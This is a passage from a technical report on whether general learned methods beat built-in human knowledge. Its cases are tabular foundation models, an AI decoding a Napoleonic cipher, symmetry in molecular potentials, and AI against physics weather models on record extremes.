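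The approach helps even in the genomics case. TabBench-Bio is a benchmark of biomedical tables with up to 10,000 columns and only 100 labelled rows. In the November 2026 results that *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reproduces, the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, has an Elo rating of 1,240, compared with 1,000 for an untuned random forest (another method based on decision trees). It therefore beats the random forest in about 80% of comparisons. It may still not be accurate enough to choose a patient's treatment.

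*Beyond IID* looked for harder cases, using 142 tables with up to a million training rows. Models of this kind clearly won on half of the tables, tied on another 20%, and clearly lost to tuned trees or ordinary neural networks on 42. Several of the study's authors work for Prior Labs, which makes these losses more convincing. Once the study accounted for size, only two things reliably predicted poor results: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from a group absent from the training rows, such as a new hospital.

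Boosted trees do best where data is plentiful, which makes sense because what a model learned from other data helps less when the table itself contains enough to learn from. Sources disagree on how much data that takes. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 beat trees tuned for eight hours on its own set of 13 tables with 100,000 to a million rows, whereas *Beyond IID* found the same model far behind on 22 large tables. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* offers a rule of thumb, based on another company's benchmark, that favours trees for yes-or-no questions above about 44,000 rows. It also favours trees for smaller tables with many categorical columns.

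The problem of the unfamiliar hospital is more serious for this report's question, because it can occur with any amount of data. For *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), Prior Labs changed the generator so that some invented tables also test the network on a new group. On real tables with up to 100,000 rows, the new model matches the best rivals at predicting for new groups. But Prior Labs let it see which group each row belonged to, a column the benchmark normally removes from many of these tables.

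These results are better evidence about where a learning system's knowledge comes from than about whether general methods beat engineered ones, since boosted trees learn too.

### Human knowledge in the invented tables

People wrote the program that generates the synthetic training tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls TabPFN's prior "user-defined" and says that the model's uncertainty estimates are closely tied to it. One can therefore object that the method still relies on human knowledge, supplied through the prior.

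The experiments support the objection. Qu and colleagues removed or replaced one part of TabICLv2 at a time, and the generator mattered most. With the previous model's generator, the new network did worse than the old one. They had designed the new generator mostly without experimental feedback, following general principles such as making the tables as varied as possible. They chose eight types of random function, including smooth curves, plateaus and decision trees.

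A model can also do badly on patterns that its generator leaves out. *Seldon TFM family* describes a test in which the answer depends on whether sin(50x) is positive, so it flips rapidly as x increases. The best possible accuracy was 94.5%. Seldon, a model from the company Neuralk-AI that also trains only on invented tables, reached 91.7%, but TabICLv2 scored 50%, no better than chance, although the table had 2,000 rows. Prior Labs had noticed a similar weakness in its own earlier model and fixed it for TabPFN-3 by adding better wave-like functions to the generator. This fix looks a lot like the old habit of patching a program by hand whenever it fails.

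A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that none of this is knowledge of medicine or engineering. The lay summary of *TabICLv2* lists predicting diseases and the efficiency of solar cells as uses of the same approach, and its designers didn't need to know about either subject. The invented tables may not be essential, since Qu and colleagues note that another model, TabDPT, can compete after training on real tables.

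The reply is right about the type of knowledge, but TabPFN still differs from AlphaZero. AlphaZero practised on real games, whereas TabPFN practised on tables from a generator built on people's guess at what real tables are like, and that practice helps only as far as the guess is good. In this report's terms, TabPFN is a hybrid, because people engineered the generator and the network learned how to predict. It shows that compute can largely replace data from the task itself, provided someone can write a broad enough description of similar tasks.

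### Old ciphers and new proteins

Large language models bring in data from elsewhere less deliberately, since nobody designs their training text for the task at hand. In September 2026 the engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded letter from 1809, which Napoleon had ordered his stepson Eugène to send to General Marmont. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the letter has about 1,300 signs, 155 of them different, and common letters of the alphabet have several signs each. The model copied out the signs, searched the web and found a partial key for 33 of them. A historian had catalogued the key without connecting it to this letter. The model then worked out most of the remaining signs.

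The letter's 1,300 signs are very little text, but they are enough to find the key if the reader already knows French. If each of the 155 different signs stood for one of 26 letters, there would be 26^155 possible keys, or about 2^729. Nearly all of them turn the text into gibberish. Suppose, as a rough figure, that the regularities of French rule out seven-eighths of the remaining keys with each sign read. Each sign then cuts the number of keys by a factor of 2³, so about 243 signs would be enough in principle to leave a single key. The real letter was a little different, because some signs stood for whole words.

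The answer was also easy to check, because a wrong key would hardly produce coherent French and we still have Napoleon's instructions for what the letter should contain. The widely reported six hours was only the model's running time. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) says that Church's own work took a few evenings.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. He added that some of the rest may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help (AFP, in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*).

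A laboratory test can check whether a protein design works. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, and about 11% did. Specialised biology models helped the general-purpose models supply the sequences and choose candidates.

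An 11% success rate can be very useful in a search, where a failed design wastes only one test, though it would be terrible in a finished product. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 designs binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. To judge how much the general model contributed, we would also need to know how often the specialised models alone succeed on the same targets.

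In both cases, there is little data on the task itself but a lot of related data, and there is a reliable way to reject wrong answers. For someone with a rare disease, the data may be similar, but there is no such way to reject a wrong treatment if the only way to find out whether it suits them is to try it.

### When neither route helps

The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* reports that even in the solved letter, five signs remain ambiguous because each appears only once. The surrounding words sometimes settle what such a sign means, but if two readings both make good sense, more compute won't help determine which is right.

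The same problem can be put exactly. Take two explanations, A and B, of some data. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(A)/P(B) × P(data | A)/P(data | B)

If both explanations make the data equally probable, the last ratio is 1 and the data don't shift the odds. A bigger network or a longer search can calculate these numbers more accurately, but it can't change them.

In the genomics study, the levels of two genes might rise and fall together across all 100 patients. If only one of the genes causes the disease, no analysis of those patients' gene levels can identify it. Adding patients from elsewhere, however many, would help only if the two levels differed in some of them.

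Bob has a similar problem with future fraud. Suppose fraudsters invent a trick that looks just like an honest purchase in the bank's records. Old payments can't reveal it, and generated payments can help only if the person who writes the generator thinks of the trick first.

Two models of the coolant in a new type of reactor might agree at every temperature engineers have tested but disagree at the temperature of a serious accident. Records from other reactors help only if their coolant behaves the same way, and that may be unknown. Until someone measures the coolant at that temperature, or has a physical reason to rule out one of the models, a learned prediction there only reflects its assumptions.

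## Built-in physical knowledge in molecular models

Chemists know that rotating a molecule leaves its energy exactly unchanged, and each training example for a molecular model takes a lot of computation to produce. If built-in knowledge ever makes a learned model improve faster, rather than just start ahead, it should do so in this field. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) contrast Sutton's essay with the view that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world. They leave open whether building in such truths still helps at the largest scales.

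### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the position r and chemical element a of every atom and gives the energy of the whole arrangement:

V(r₁, a₁, …, r_N, a_N)

The force on atom j depends on how steeply the potential energy V changes with the atom's position r_j: f_j = −∂V/∂r_j. A simulation program calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Following a molecule for 100 picoseconds (a ten-billionth of a second) in steps of half a femtosecond takes 200,000 repetitions.

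Traditionally, people wrote V by hand as a fairly simple formula, which is quick to compute but not very accurate. The accurate way is to calculate what the electrons are doing, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT is far too slow to repeat 200,000 times for anything but a small system. As a compromise, researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms, train a network to reproduce the energies and forces, and use that network, called a learned potential, in the simulation.

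Every training example therefore requires a quantum calculation, and Creed and colleagues note that producing the dataset usually takes more computation than any other step. The largest public collections now have over 100 million examples, so data is not scarce throughout the field. But more accurate quantum methods require much more computation per example, and data from these methods is still scarce.

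### Building in rotation

If R is a rotation, then

V(Rr) = V(r) and f(Rr) = R·f(r)

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged (invariance) and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount (equivariance). An equivariant network has both properties for every rotation, whatever its parameter values, and so has them even before training.

An ordinary network receives the coordinates as plain numbers, so a rotated water molecule is a new input. The simplest fix is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't affect. Another is to represent each atom with vectors as well as numbers, and to allow only operations that keep the vectors rotating with the molecule, such as adding two vectors or scaling one by a factor that depends only on lengths. More elaborate networks use quantities of higher order ℓ, each with 2ℓ + 1 components. A plain number has ℓ = 0, a vector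 has ℓ = 1, and higher orders describe in finer detail how an atom's neighbours are arranged around it.

The alternative is data augmentation, which means training an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each example. The copies need no new DFT calculations, because the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with the molecule, but training on them takes compute. People still supply the knowledge about rotation, but they put it into the training data instead of the network.

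### Four networks, four exponents

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four networks on 34 million molecules with an average of about 27 atoms. All four networks represent each atom as a list of numbers and repeatedly update it using messages from neighbouring atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained each network at a range of sizes, showing it every molecule once, and recorded the lowest error at each level of compute. They then fitted the power law from the premise-by-premise section with the floor set to zero.

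| Network | Treatment of rotation | F | Exponent | Predicted error at 1,000 PFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None built in | 0.928 | 0.142 | 0.35 |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.775 | 0.173 | 0.23 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, with up to four atoms per message | 0.488 | 0.255 | 0.084 |
| eSEN | Higher-order objects | 0.703 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

A PFLOP here is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, an amount of work and not a speed. The error combines energies and forces in rescaled units.

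eSEN's error is about three-quarters of the unconstrained network's at 1 PFLOP and an eighth at 1,000 PFLOPs. Each doubling of compute removes 24% of eSEN's error but only 9% of the unconstrained network's. On its own curve, the unconstrained network would need over 2 billion PFLOPs to match the error of 0.043 that eSEN reaches at 1,000 PFLOPs, which is more than two million times as much compute. Equivariant networks tend to use hardware less efficiently, but the ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of training time.

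GemNet-OC starts ahead of eSEN but improves more slowly. Their crossover point is

C* = (0.703/0.488)^(1/(0.403 − 0.255)) ≈ 12 PFLOPs

In these measurements, the network with the more elaborate built-in geometry performed worse at small scale and better at large scale, the reverse of Sutton's examples. Someone who compared the two networks only at 5 PFLOPs would have picked the wrong one for a larger project.

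The exponents for data matter even more in a field that pays for each example. They rise from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.75 for eSEN. When data is the bottleneck, halving the error therefore takes about nine times as many molecules for the unconstrained network and 2.5 times as many for eSEN.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried other ways of giving the unconstrained network the symmetry. Penalizing the network during training for breaking the symmetry took six times the compute per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations improved them only slightly. In another test, they trained the network on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. It overfitted until they added rotated copies, after which it followed the same curve as before, with an exponent of 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing.

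### Is symmetry the cause?

Rotation alone can't explain why the exponents of EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN in the table run from 0.173 to 0.403, because all three models respect it. Even within eSEN, raising the highest order from ℓ = 2 to ℓ = 4 increased the exponent, although both versions are equivariant. The three models also differ in other ways. For example, GemNet-OC's messages came from atoms up to 10 ångströms away, compared with 6 for the others (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre).

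Theory also predicts that building in symmetry speeds up improvement. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem tied the speedup to the dimensions that a continuous symmetry removes, and Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate its expected size for molecules in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Rotations and translations together remove six dimensions, so the exponent should grow by a fraction 6/(d − 6), where d is the number of coordinates. A molecule of 27 atoms has 81 coordinates, so the gain is 6/75, or 8%. That would raise an exponent of 0.142 to about 0.153, whereas eSEN's exponent is nearly three times 0.142.

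The more likely explanation is that eSEN describes the geometry around each atom in more detail, and that equivariance makes such a description workable. This is still physical knowledge that people built in, so it counts against the premise that such knowledge gives only a head start. But adding rotational symmetry to another network won't necessarily triple its exponent.

An earlier experiment isolates symmetry better. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers to predict the objects' positions a moment later. One transformer was equivariant and the other was not, but their designs were otherwise as similar as possible. The equivariant one had about half the loss of the other at every compute budget between 10 and 10,000 PFLOPs. The scaling exponents were 0.236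 for the equivariant transformer and 0.268 for the ordinary one, with overlapping margins of error. In this experiment, symmetry reduced the loss by a roughly constant factor, as the usual view of network design predicts.

Taken at face value, those two exponents put the crossover near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest compute budget in the experiment. But the exponents' margins of error overlap, so there may be no crossover.

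Most of the equivariant model's advantage could also disappear when measured in training time, at least until someone writes faster code. Halving the loss would take the ordinary transformer about 13 times as much compute, but two models with the same nominal operation count could differ as much as tenfold in actual training time, and the equivariant code was one of the main causes. Brehmer and colleagues also found that training on rotated copies of the data made the ordinary transformer just as data-efficient, provided it made thousands of passes through the data.

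### Limits of the molecular curves

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh worked at academic scale, with each run on a single GPU. Their largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters, compared with 79 million for the largest unconstrained network. Their fitted error floors were near zero, but a small floor is hard to detect on a short curve. It would affect eSEN first because eSEN has the lowest error.

A bigger concern is that the "no symmetry" baseline was a basic message-passing network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a plain transformer, but it stopped improving almost immediately. A better network without built-in rotational symmetry might have a much larger exponent than 0.142.

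Exponents also change with the data. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained three types of network on materials data and found that the exponent and the apparent floor depended on the network, the quantity predicted, how the training set was sampled, and the test set. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a similar gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network on a more varied set of 4 million molecules, so the ranking may be more reliable than the exact numbers.

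### Unconstrained networks at larger scale

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tests PET, a network in which a transformer processes each atom's neighbourhood and nothing forces the output to rotate correctly. The largest version has 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, it practically tied with eSEN, scoring 0.924 to 0.925 on a measure that penalises both missed materials and false alarms. It was clearly better at predicting how well materials conduct heat, with an error of 0.119 against eSEN's 0.170.

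The results on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and protein fragments, are more informative because they cover two model sizes. The small eSEN had lower force errors than the small PET on six of the seven test sets. The large PET had lower force errors than the large eSEN on five of the seven, and lower energy errors on all seven. This is consistent with a crossover in favour of the general method, but two sizes show only a very rough trend. Bigi and colleagues could also only estimate, from running speeds, that the two large models had taken about the same compute to train, and PET made three times as many passes through the data.

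PET still relies on some physics, despite being called "unconstrained". It has translation symmetry and the interchangeability of atoms built in, it trained on rotated and mirrored copies, and its Matbench scores come from averaging over rotations. Energy conservation also mattered. A network runs two to three times faster if it outputs forces directly instead of calculating them as the slope of an energy, but the forces may not conserve energy. A version of PET that did this had an average error of 23 gigapascals in predicting how strongly materials resist shearing, compared with 8.7 for the version that conserved energy. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for a first stage of training, where they save compute.

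Small violations of symmetry can also have large effects. One crystal structure of titanium is symmetric but unstable at low temperature. An equivariant model gives exactly zero force there, so the simulated crystal keeps that structure. With PET, tiny asymmetries in the predicted forces pushed the crystal into a different structure. That may be useful when looking for stable materials, but it would mislead someone who wanted to study the original structure. Removing the part of the forces that breaks the symmetry fixes this, but it again requires a person who knows the symmetry.

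Kreiman, Bai and colleagues removed much more of the built-in physical knowledge in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). Their transformer has a billion parameters and receives raw coordinates, with no list of which atoms are neighbours. They compared it with a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained on the same 4 million molecules with about the same compute.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
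|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17 | 26 |

A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy used at the atomic scale. The transformer predicted energy slightly more accurately. It also ran faster despite its size, because current chips and software suit transformers well. But its force errors were 41% higher, which is a real weakness because simulations rely on forces.

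The transformer learned a lot of physics. In its early layers, the attention weight between two atoms falls roughly as 1/r², as electrostatic force does, and drops off at around 6 to 12 Å, close to the cutoff that designers usually set by hand. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, though the training data included rotated copies, which helped the network learn this symmetry.

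### How all of these results could be right

If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves are extended to the roughly 85,000 PFLOPs that Kreiman and colleagues used, an unconstrained network would have about 25 times eSEN's error. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer had only 1.4 times eSEN's force error, and its energy error was lower than eSEN's. The datasets and error measures differ, but hardly enough to explain such a gap. The exponent of 0.142 must largely reflect the basic message-passing network, rather than the absence of built-in symmetry in general.

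The training recipe explains part of the difference. Kreiman and colleagues got a transformer to work where Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's had failed by training it to predict rounded values first and then exact ones. Training still sometimes became unstable, and they had to restart it with smaller steps. The comparison also gave eSEN little chance to benefit from its larger exponent. It was a small network trained repeatedly on the same 4 million molecules, and extra compute improves a model less and less when the data is fixed. As models approach an error floor, their errors become similar even if they improved at very different rates.

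The benefit of built-in physical knowledge also depends on the amount of data. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) tested hand-designed encodings of distances and angles. They helped with 4 million training molecules, but with 102 million the network often did as well or slightly better without them. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) found a similar pattern for a training objective that encourages a network to learn rotational symmetry. With limited data, the objective cut the energy error to 58 meV per atom, from 120 when the network was only trained on rotated copies of the molecules. With millions of molecules, the two methods were about equal on energy, though the objective still improved force predictions.

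*Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports equivariant models that have leading speeds and need much less compute to train on very large datasets. This weakens one of the best arguments for unconstrained networks, which is that they run faster. Falling compute costs and better software therefore don't automatically favour the general method.

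The evidence suggests that built-in geometry helps most when examples are few, and that a well-designed general network can close most of the gap when it has tens of millions. A chemist with a small dataset may still be able to use a general network that has already learned about rotation from other people's quantum calculations. Bigi and colleagues took a PET model already trained on a large dataset and trained it further on one over a thousand times smaller. Its error was half that of a model trained on the small dataset alone, and it needed less than a twentieth as many training passes.

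Neither approach makes up for training on the wrong kind of examples. A network can't learn from rotated copies of a molecule what happens when the molecule is stretched. Creed and colleagues describe how potentials trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions underestimate the energy of distorted arrangements. They also cite a carefully chosen set of 400,000 structures that produced models that matched or outperformed those trained on a set 250 times larger.

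### Which symmetries to build in

To estimate how hard each symmetry is to learn, Bigi and colleagues count the copies of a structure that augmentation would need. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π·4², or about 200 Å². Covering that area with patches of 0.1² Å² takes about 20,000 rotated copies. For a crystal whose pattern repeats every 10 Å, covering shifts in all three directions takes (10/0.1)³, or a million, copies.

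| Symmetry | Copies needed | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (flipping every position through the centre) | 2 | Sometimes left out, even of equivariant networks |
| Rotation | About 20,000 | Disputed |
| Translation, in a repeating 10 Å cell | About 1 million | Almost always built in |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² | Almost always built in |

Outside a repeating crystal, translation would need infinitely many copies.

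The ranking fits what designers do, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. The figure for rotation counts only the directions in which one atom can lie. The structure can also spin about each direction, which at the same resolution gives 250 positions per direction and a total of about 5 million, more than for translation. Networks can also generalise between copies. Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer an artificial ordering of the atoms, and it learned to ignore that ordering almost completely. Shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, although no training set could contain anything like 30! orderings.

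The count therefore has to be weighed against how hard the symmetry is to build in. Reordering takes almost no effort to build in, because a sum of messages from the neighbours is the same in any order. Translation is also easy, since the network can use relative positions, so there is no reason to make a network learn either. Inversion is so easy to learn that building it in may not be worth even a modest effort. Rotation is an exact symmetry that a network can learn, but it is hard to build in, so the right choice depends on the resources available. Building it in makes sense with a few thousand computationally demanding quantum calculations and no suitable pretrained model, but with 100 million examples it may be better to let the network learn it.

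This rule applies only to knowledge that is exactly true. Most of these networks also assume that atoms beyond some cutoff distance don't affect each other directly, which is only an approximation. Creed and colleagues cite a study in which models with such a cutoff predicted a liquid accurately but failed on its vapour and on small clusters. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, letting every atom attend to every other still helped at 102 million molecules, but the hand-designed encodings no longer did. Sutton's warning about built-in knowledge applies much more to the cutoff than to rotation.

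## Rare weather extremes: physics models against learned models

In weather forecasting, a mature engineered method and several learned ones predict the same days, and anyone can compare their forecasts with what happened. A standard training set covers the whole globe every six hours from 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 snapshots. By definition, none of them contains a temperature above the record for that period, so a model trained on this large dataset has no examples of weather that breaks those records.

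### How the two kinds of model work

A physics model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations of motion for them step by step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading one. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, is a single run on a grid of about 9 km. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

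A learned model is a network f that predicts how the atmosphere will change over the next several hours. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write this as

x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t. Feeding each prediction back in gives a forecast for several days. Most such networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older ECMWF physics model. They contain no equations of motion, and they produce a forecast in minutes on a single GPU.

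### Physics ahead on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the physics-based model HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. A record was any value in a land grid cell more extreme than every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, though one heatwave can account for many heat records.

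The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The learned models forecast too few records. They also underestimated heat records by more when those records exceeded the old ones by a wider margin, as if their predictions were softly capped near the old maximum. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

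Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws hold beyond them. If so, training longer on the same historical data would not help, and the bitter lesson would fail in the cases where forecasts matter most. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author of the study, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

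### Why a forecast of the mean misses extremes

There is another possible explanation. Developers usually train models like these three to minimise squared error or something similar. If Y is the uncertain outcome and x the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])²

Only the second term depends on the forecast x, and it is zero when x is the mean of the possible outcomes. Training therefore pushes the network towards the mean.

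In an invented town, the record high is 38 °C. On 90 of 100 summer days, the high is certain to be 30 °C. On each of the other ten, it will be 40 °C if hot air arrives and 30 °C if it doesn't, and forecasters know only that the two are equally likely. Five of the ten turn out hot. Forecasting the mean, 35 °C, for all ten days gives the smallest average squared error, but it never predicts a record.

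A run of a perfect physics model would instead give one possible future. It would predict 40 °C on about half of the doubtful days, at random. It would therefore forecast about the right number of records and correctly predict about half of those that occur.

| Forecast | Squared error, all 100 days | Squared error, the 5 hot days | Hot days with a record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 25 | None |
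| Single realisation | 5 | 50 | Half |
| 40 °C every day | 95 | 0 | All |

### The forecaster's dilemma

The forecast in the last row is useless, but it gets a perfect score on the hot days because scoring only those days leaves out its 95 false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, forecasters benefit from always predicting one. In the paper's simulation, an ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, and a deliberately bad one that added 2.5 to every prediction had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the ideal forecast.

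The same simulation can explain the apparent cap. When the outcome was y, the ideal forecast averaged only y/3. The shortfall, 2y/3, was therefore larger for more extreme outcomes, even though the forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors that grow with the record margin therefore don't show that a model is unable to extrapolate.

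Zhang and colleagues ran tests to guard against the dilemma. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down and compared the share of records it caught with the share of its record forecasts that came true. HRES still did better on this test, which counts false alarms. In another, they scored only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES again did better.

In the invented town, a run that differs from the mean only by chance has a larger squared error than the mean on the hot days too, 50 compared with 25. Being a single realisation therefore isn't enough to explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. Its forecasts there must have been systematically closer to the extreme, either because they were based on better information about when records were coming or because HRES predicts extremes more often in general.

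### A ranking that changes with the score

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these possibilities. Zhang also led the earlier study. The paper compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time, and were scored against the same analysis.

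When only the observed records were scored, HRES generally did best, as before. On a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did worst at longer lead times and Aurora was generally best. A third score measured only how informative each model's forecasts were after recalibration. On that score, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. Further analysis found that the models' forecasts were similarly informative about extremes and that the models differed mainly in how readily they forecast them.

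| Heat records, all lead times | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The weighted score also treats missed records and false alarms unequally. If the record is 38 °C, a forecast of 37 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C gets a one-point penalty, while a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 37 °C gets three. Few people who issue heat warnings would penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a missed record.

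Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For every thousand heat records, HRES predicts about 263 more than Aurora and raises about 878 more false alarms. On these counts, HRES is the better choice if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. But a forecaster who knows that Aurora tends to underestimate extremes can also issue a warning when its forecast is slightly below the record.

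Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) had already measured how much such a correction could achieve, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each single forecast for 2020 into probabilities for a range of outcomes, based on what had followed forecasts of that size. In the invented town, a forecast of 35 °C would become an even chance of 40 °C. After the conversion, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, rain and air pressure at every lead time. These results are an upper limit on what the forecasts could offer, because the correction was fitted and scored on the same year.

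### Forecasting probabilities instead of the mean

Newer learned models produce ensembles, so they don't have to compress several possible futures into one number. Some of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two members drawn at random from the ensemble, and y is what happened. A lower score is better. The first term is small when members are close to the outcome, and the second lowers the score when members differ from one another. On a doubtful day in the invented town, an ensemble with every member at 35 °C scores 5. If half the members are at 30 °C and half at 40 °C, the first term is still 5, but two random members now differ by 5 °C on average, so the score falls to 2.5. Training on this score therefore favours ensembles that keep the possibility of a record.

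*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned ensembles against ECMWF's physics ensemble. WeatherNext 2 is trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), while WeatherGen, a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, learns to turn random noise into plausible weather. The test covered forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, all started from ECMWF's operational analyses.

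Depending on lead time, 39–45% of observed heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every physics member's forecast, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

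These percentages cover only days when a record was broken, so they are open to the forecaster's dilemma too. An ensemble can miss fewer records by spreading its members more widely. For example, Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics ensemble's mean and spread at each location, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. This simple hybrid missed 9–16% of records, as few as WeatherNext 2, but forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they happened.

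The learned models still beat the physics ensembles when false alarms were counted. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the raw physics ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the adjusted physics ensemble's was 14% better. WeatherNext 2 also forecast records almost exactly as often as they occurred. These results are much stronger evidence than the miss rates, and they contradict the idea that learned models must fail once the temperature passes the old record.

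How the models compare depends on the data used to check their forecasts. The learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records at 5,778 weather stations, while the physics ensemble missed 62–63%. When the forecasts were checked against ERA5 instead, the physics ensemble was sometimes ahead. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Part of a model's apparent skill at forecasting records is therefore skill at reproducing a particular reconstruction of the weather.

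### Far beyond the record

Most records are broken by a small margin, so Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how well models forecast larger margins. They compared four learned ensembles with the physics ensemble, also over land in 2022, and measured each margin in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. Two days ahead, the learned models' heat scores were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

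But that growing advantage came mostly from avoiding false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, judged by ERA5. On the 28 cases that did occur, counting each grid cell and time separately, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's, but 28 cases are too few to show which model would do better in an unprecedented heatwave. The results for cold are more convincing. On 203 cases at least as far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error in the tail of the distribution was about half the physics ensemble's.

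A local record also isn't necessarily new to a model trained on the whole globe. The hottest July day ever in London would be ordinary in Baghdad, and the training data cover both cities. These tests therefore show that a learned model can forecast weather that is unprecedented in one place, possibly by using what it learned from other places. They are weaker evidence that it can forecast weather that has no precedent anywhere.

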